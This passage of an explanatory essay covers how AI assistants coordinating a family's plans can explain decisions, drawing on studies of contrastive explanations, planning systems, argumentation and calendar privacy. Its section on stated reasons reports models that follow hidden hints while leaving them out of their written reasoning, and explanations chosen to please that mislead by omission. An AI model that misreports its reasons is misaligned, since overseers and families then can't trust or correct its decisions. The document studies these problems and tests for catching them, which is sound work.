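2. The program solves the problem again. It maximises α × (quality of the result) − β × (number of changes from the original). A large α gives the best available alternative, and a large β gives a shorter explanation.
3. The program lists the differences for each person. If Alice's bed would replace Bob's, and the beds are worth 2 to her and 4 to him, the group would lose 2.

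Suppose Maya's father asks why the assistants didn't choose A. The education assistant would score three points higher under A than under B, but the household assistant would score five points lower, leaving it worse off than under the fallback.

Maya is more likely to ask why she has to work on Saturday. If Saturday must stay free, C is the only option left that both assistants would accept, so the honest answer is that she could work for an hour tonight after an early dinner instead. She ranked C above B, so she may well ask for it. The explanation would then have failed to persuade her, but it would have shown her an alternative she could ask for.

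A counterfactual explanation instead tells a person which inputs would have led to the result they wanted. This can be useful, but it can also teach people what to exaggerate. If the explanation shows that reporting a fallback of 6 would have ruled out an unwelcome plan, the household assistant could report 6 next week even if that is false.

Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'*, build the contrast from a simulated negotiation. Their system divides tasks among a team. If a member proposes a different division, the system uses everybody's true costs to show how the talks would have continued from that proposal, and that the member would have ended up no better off. For example, if Maya proposed D, the system would show the education assistant refusing and the talks moving on to B or C.

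People who had objected to a division rated how convincing they found this explanation and two others, on a scale from 1 to 5. A bare statement that their teammates wouldn't accept their proposal scored 2.33 in a cooking task and 2.8 in a class project. A full list of everyone's costs scored 4 and 3.4, and the simulated negotiation scored 4 and 4.4. The simulated negotiation was therefore at least as convincing as the full list, while revealing less about their teammates. But the study had only 38 participants, and only those who objected gave ratings.

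### One explanation for a parent, one for Maya

The assistants could send her father this:

> Maya will study from 20:45 to 21:30 tonight and from 10:00 to 10:45 on Saturday, if she agrees. Film night moves to Saturday evening. The closest alternative, an hour tonight after an early dinner, was slightly better for her revision but much worse for dinner. Under your rule, we chose the more balanced plan. We ruled out 90 minutes tonight because it ends too late, and skipping study because her exam is on Monday. If you don't mind eating early and let us know by 17:00, we'll compare the plans again.

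And Maya this:

> We'd like you to revise for 45 minutes tonight, finishing at 21:30, and for 45 minutes on Saturday at 10:00. We know this takes part of your Saturday, and we didn't count that in our scores. A free evening would leave too little time for revision before Monday. You could do an hour tonight instead and keep Saturday free, but everyone would have to eat early. If you prefer that, you can say no to Saturday by 17:00 without giving a reason.

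Both messages describe the same plan, runner-up and deadline. They draw different contrasts because Maya's father probably wonders about dinner and the film, while Maya wonders about her evening and her Saturday. The readers' options also differ, since he can correct the household assistant's view of early dinners and she can refuse the Saturday session.

The two messages must not contradict each other, since the family may compare them. Telling Maya's father that she was keen on Saturdays, while telling Maya that he had insisted on them, might please them both briefly.

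### Do explanations make people more satisfied?

Zehtabi and colleagues showed 207 computer science students results that were deliberately bad for them. The students rated their satisfaction and wish to complain from 1 to 5, before and after an explanation. The table gives average ratings for the storage problem and a wedding seating problem.

| Explanation | Storage: satisfaction | Storage: wish to complain | Wedding: satisfaction | Wedding: wish to complain |
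|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 1.52 | 4.32 | 1.14 | 4.42 |
| "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated" | 1.58 | 4.11 | 1.40 | 4.15 |
| The group's total loss under the alternative | 2.20 | 3.79 | 2.18 | 3.77 |
| Changes for each person | 2.77 | 2.97 | 2.54 | 3.42 |

The contrastive explanations clearly helped more than the apology, but average satisfaction stayed below the midpoint of 3. In a second study with 40 people, contrastive explanations reduced participants' wish to complain by more than counterfactual ones did in the storage problem, but not in the wedding problem.

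Other experiments found no benefit. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and co-authors, 2025) reports an experiment in which 271 people were shown a system that picks restaurants for five friends, one of whom has unusual tastes. Participants got no explanation, a sentence (for example, that the restaurant had the highest total rating), or the sentence with a chart. Neither version significantly improved their understanding. When asked what change would alter the recommendation, they were right 52% of the time without an explanation, 54% with the sentence, and 53% with the sentence and chart. An earlier study cited in the paper found that explanations had no effect on satisfaction or perceived fairness.

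The difference may lie in what people already knew. The restaurant participants could see every friend's ratings, so they learned little from the sentence. The furniture owners learned how their alternative would leave other people worse off. If this is right, Maya's parents will gain little from a reminder of the rule they chose and more from learning that C was the runner-up. In the restaurant study, people also understood a rule that protects the least satisfied friend better than one that counts ratings above a threshold. A family might reasonably prefer a rule it can understand, even if another rule is slightly better.

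Comparing the outcome with what a person wanted seems to help most when they have done badly. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) reviews a voting experiment in which comparing the winner with the participant's favourite raised satisfaction most when the winner was their last choice, as B is for Maya. It also describes a rent-splitting website whose users thought the result unfair when they saw only their own share, and fair when they saw everyone's preferences and shares. Who writes the explanation may matter too. According to *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021), groups were more satisfied with a decision when a member had written the explanation, so Maya's mother could add a line of her own.

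Choosing explanations by how much they satisfy people is risky, though. Kraus and colleagues propose using machine learning to pick the explanation that will please a given person most. They assume every candidate explanation is true, but a true explanation can still mislead by omission. Maya would probably complain less if the message left out option C, because she wouldn't know that a plan she prefers was available.

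### MAP: showing the rules and taking corrections

Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025), in *MAP*, built a system that plans for several people, shows how it reached the plan and accepts corrections. It has three stages, which they adapted from a method for resolving human conflicts:

1. **Reflection.** One agent breaks the request into small questions, such as "What is Blaine's schedule?", and another searches everyone's stored preferences for the answers.
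2. **Analysis.** A planning agent drafts a plan and resolves the conflicts. On request, it lists the rules it used and gives its reasons.
3. **Feedback.** The user corrects the plan or the rules, and the planning agent tries again.

Lee and colleagues compared MAP with a single GPT-4 chat agent on three tasks: booking meeting rooms, running a care robot and setting the temperature in a shared house. Each task had three invented users, 60 rules and 12 conflicts. The single agent found only about half of the preferences in some tests and resolved as few as 30% of the conflicts. MAP did much better on all three tasks.

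Twelve people then used MAP to plan the invented users' weeks, and Lee and colleagues interviewed them. Ten thought that finding and resolving conflicts was a good job for an AI system, because keeping track of everyone's wishes is tiring. Eight valued the analysis and feedback stages, and four of them used the explanations to check plans against the list of rules.

Seven participants ran into failures, such as missed rules or conflicts that MAP misread. One complained that it sometimes favoured their preferences over a roommate's and sometimes did the opposite. Participants wanted MAP to flag preferences it was unsure about and to compare the rules it had used with the full list. The comparison would be especially useful because someone who has forgotten a rule may not notice that it is missing from the rules applied. If the household assistant overlooks the rule that Maya decides about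 her Saturdays, a family member who has forgotten that rule would need the full list to notice the omission.

The study had no comparison group, and nobody had to live with the plans. It gives good ideas for design but little evidence about whether the person who loses out would accept the result.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

MAP's planning agent explains its own plan, as most assistants would, but a language model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its choice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that influenced the decision and correctly describes how they worked together. An explanation can meet this standard even if the reasoning it describes is poor.

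Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by hiding a hint in the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models frequently gave the answer the hint suggested without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Other work found that models kept writing out their reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, so an assistant's reasons for an easy choice between two options deserve less trust than its working on a hard calculation. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) adds that training rewards models for giving reasons that people find acceptable, which may not be the real basis for their answers.

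Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured how well models can report the preferences that guide their choices. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on the choices of 100 invented characters, each with random preferences. A character choosing between flats, for example, might care a lot about ceiling height and little about noise. The training examples never stated these preferences. The researchers used each model's later choices to work out how much weight it gave each feature, then asked it in a separate conversation to report those weights.

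| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models had some knowledge of their own preferences, and training improved their reports. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual ones, and even 0.75 leaves more than 40% unexplained. If the household assistant reports that it cares twice as much about sleep as about dinner, the parents should treat this as a rough estimate. Newer models may do better than these old ones, although *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model.

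A more direct check is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this check. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. The investigating agent proposed that the names "max" and "min" had caused the error. With the names changed to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts.

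Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity. None helped another model predict which changes would alter the behaviour any better than it could by just reading the conversation. They caution that hint tests can also make a method look better than it is. One training method gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

The same check would work on the household assistant. Suppose it gives C a low score and gives the disturbed dinner as the reason. An auditor could run the same evening 30 times with an added note that everybody is happy to eat early. If the score doesn't rise, dinner wasn't the real reason. Such an investigation cost Karvonen and colleagues one or two dollars. That is too much trouble to repeat every Thursday, but cheap for a company that sells the assistant to thousands of families.

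### Explanations from the record

The family can avoid part of the problem by taking the explanation from the record instead of asking a model why it chose B. If ordinary code multiplied the recorded gains, the record shows exactly why B beat C. A program can insert the figures into a prepared text. If a language model then rewrites that text in a friendlier tone, the program should check that every figure still matches the record.

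*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, in which a language model collects general arguments for and against each option and gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1. For a particular case, a program drops the arguments that don't apply and calculates the option's final strength. Arguments on the same side with strengths *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on have a combined strength of 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…, so each extra one adds less than it would alone. If *s* is the option's starting strength and *d* is the difference between the two sides' combined strengths, the final strength is *s* + (1 − *s*)*d* when the arguments for the option are stronger, and *s* − *sd* when the arguments against it are stronger.

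Suppose option B starts at 0.5. "Dinner stays undisturbed" supports it with a strength of 0.6. "Maya often misses Saturdays" would count against it only if she attended fewer than half of them. She attends most, so the program drops this argument. B's score is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If Maya adds "I lose my only free morning" with a strength of 0.5, the supporting side leads by 0.1 and B falls to 0.55. Anyone can see that Maya's new argument caused the drop. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a related public web tool that displays such arguments for yes-or-no questions and lets users challenge them.

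ArgEval performed competitively with a language model at recommending treatments for a brain tumour, while using much less computation. But a language model still set the strengths, just as one may have given C its score of 5. A record accurately shows how the scores led to the decision, but not why a model chose those scores. For the scores themselves, the family needs either a formula based on facts or the kind of test that Karvonen and colleagues ran.

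### What an explanation can give away

A complete record would contain private information, and even a careful summary can reveal it. Kraus and colleagues describe two teachers who share a classroom and each need it for four hours. Alice gets 8:00 to 12:00 and Bob gets 12:00 to 16:00, although he would like to finish by 15:00. Suppose each must teach in one unbroken block and the school tells Bob that no other timetable works. Bob knows he could have taught from 9:00 to 13:00, so he can deduce that Alice isn't free from 13:00 to 17:00, even though nobody told him about her afternoons.

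*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the tension between coordination and privacy. Five agents with private calendars had to schedule five meetings in turn, each with three participants. Moving an existing appointment caused disruption, and only its owner's agent knew how much. In 45 of the 90 tasks, some appointments were much more disruptive to move than others. The table shows how five of the seven models did on those tasks. "Unevenness" is how far an agent's extra disruption was from the group's average, and "leakage" is an estimate of how much the other agents learned about its calendar.

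| Model | Meetings scheduled | Extra disruption | Unevenness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |

The two models that scheduled the most meetings also leaked the most. But privacy didn't always make the result unfair, since Llama 4 Maverick leaked least and shared the burden most evenly. GPT-5.4 Mini reported when it was free as often as the other models did. Its problem was that it mentioned its own burdens or constraints in only 6.3% of its messages, compared with 29.2% for the others, and its partners couldn't take into account what it left out.

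Among older scheduling programs without language models, one that sent all its costs to the organiser scheduled every meeting, while one that leaked nothing by Zou and colleagues' measure scheduled 49% of them. *PACCART* (2023) found a similar trade-off among agents that argue over who may see shared content, whose users can choose between winning more disputes and concealing more.

None of the language models revealed the private reason for an appointment, such as a visit to a clinic. An agent can therefore report how much something matters without giving the reason. But the leakage figures are probably too low, because Zou and colleagues obtained them by asking the agents what they had learned. The agents also had no incentive to misreport how much their appointments mattered.

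### When Maya has spoken in confidence

Suppose the education assistant doesn't disclose Maya's fear of failing, but gets the household assistant to agree to move tonight's session from 20:45 to 20:00 so that she has time to calm down before bed. Her father then asks why the session has moved.

| Possible answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Maya is afraid of failing and can't sleep | It breaks her confidence |
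| She was busy at 20:45 | It is false, and the calendar shows that |
| Maya told me something private | It is true, but he will ask her what it was |
| An earlier finish gives her time to wind down | It is true and relevant, but it leaves out her fear |

The last answer is the best if Maya has agreed to it. It isn't faithful by the strict definition, because it omits a factor that mattered. Every explanation should therefore carry the same notice that it may omit things a family member has said in private. If the notice appeared only when something had been left out, it would reveal that there was a secret.

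Follow-up questions could also reveal Maya's secret. Her father might ask whether the plan would have been the same if she had been sleeping well. The assistant should decline all such questions about private matters, even when it has nothing to hide, so that a refusal doesn't reveal that a secret exists. Models also tend to leak more information as a conversation continues, as the office tests of confidential records showed. It would be safer for a program with no access to Maya's conversations to write her father's explanation from a record that never contained the secret.

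Some ways of protecting privacy among strangers fail in a family. Researchers protected the users of the rent-splitting website by slightly changing the valuations they displayed. At home, saying that "someone" is anxious about Monday's exam identifies Maya, even if the figures are vague.

Confidentiality also needs a limit. If Maya says something that suggests she is in serious danger, an adult has to know. The assistant should tell her about this exception before she confides in it.

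### Turning an objection into a new rule

Suppose Maya's father answers the explanation with "We could easily have eaten early." The assistants need to find out what he wants to change.

| What he may mean | What should change |
|---|---|
| We have no plans tonight | This decision only |
| Early dinners never bother us | The household assistant's score for early dinners |
| The calendar was wrong about my shift | The calendar, and any other plan that relied on it |
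| Her exams matter more than our dinners | The family's shared priorities |

The second meaning is enough to reverse the result, even though the family's priorities stay the same. If the household assistant raises its score for C from 5 to 7, C's product of gains becomes 6 × 3 = 18, which is higher than B's 15.

If a correction applies only to tonight, the assistants can repeat the mistake next Thursday. ArgEval lets users change the general arguments, so that one objection affects every later case where the argument applies. In a case study, Dejl and colleagues substantially improved ArgEval's performance by contesting a single example. But a bad correction would apply just as widely. If Maya's complaint about losing her only free morning became a general argument against Saturday plans, it might count against a trip she wants to take.

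Frequent objectors could gain too much influence this way. Suppose the parents weight the two aims equally, and the assistants raise the weight on learning by 0.05 whenever somebody complains about too little revision. After four complaints the weight has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, which is above two thirds, so C now beats B every time under the weighted sum. The family never decided to put learning so far ahead. The weight rose because Maya's father complained four times, while Maya, who dislikes arguments, sent no messages. MAP's user study couldn't detect this problem, because the other people in each plan were invented and nobody could object to a participant's corrections.

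The assistants should count each reason once, however often somebody repeats it, but ignoring people who complain often would be unfair, since the person who keeps losing has the most to complain about. They should treat a request to change the priorities as a proposal. Whoever has authority over the subject decides, after the assistants have asked everyone affected. They should ask Maya separately, before she hears what her father thinks.

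The assistants could also use the record to test a new rule, by applying it to last term's decisions and listing the ones it would have changed. If the rule would have moved dinner on eight Thursdays out of ten, her father may realise that he only wanted it to apply in the week before an exam.
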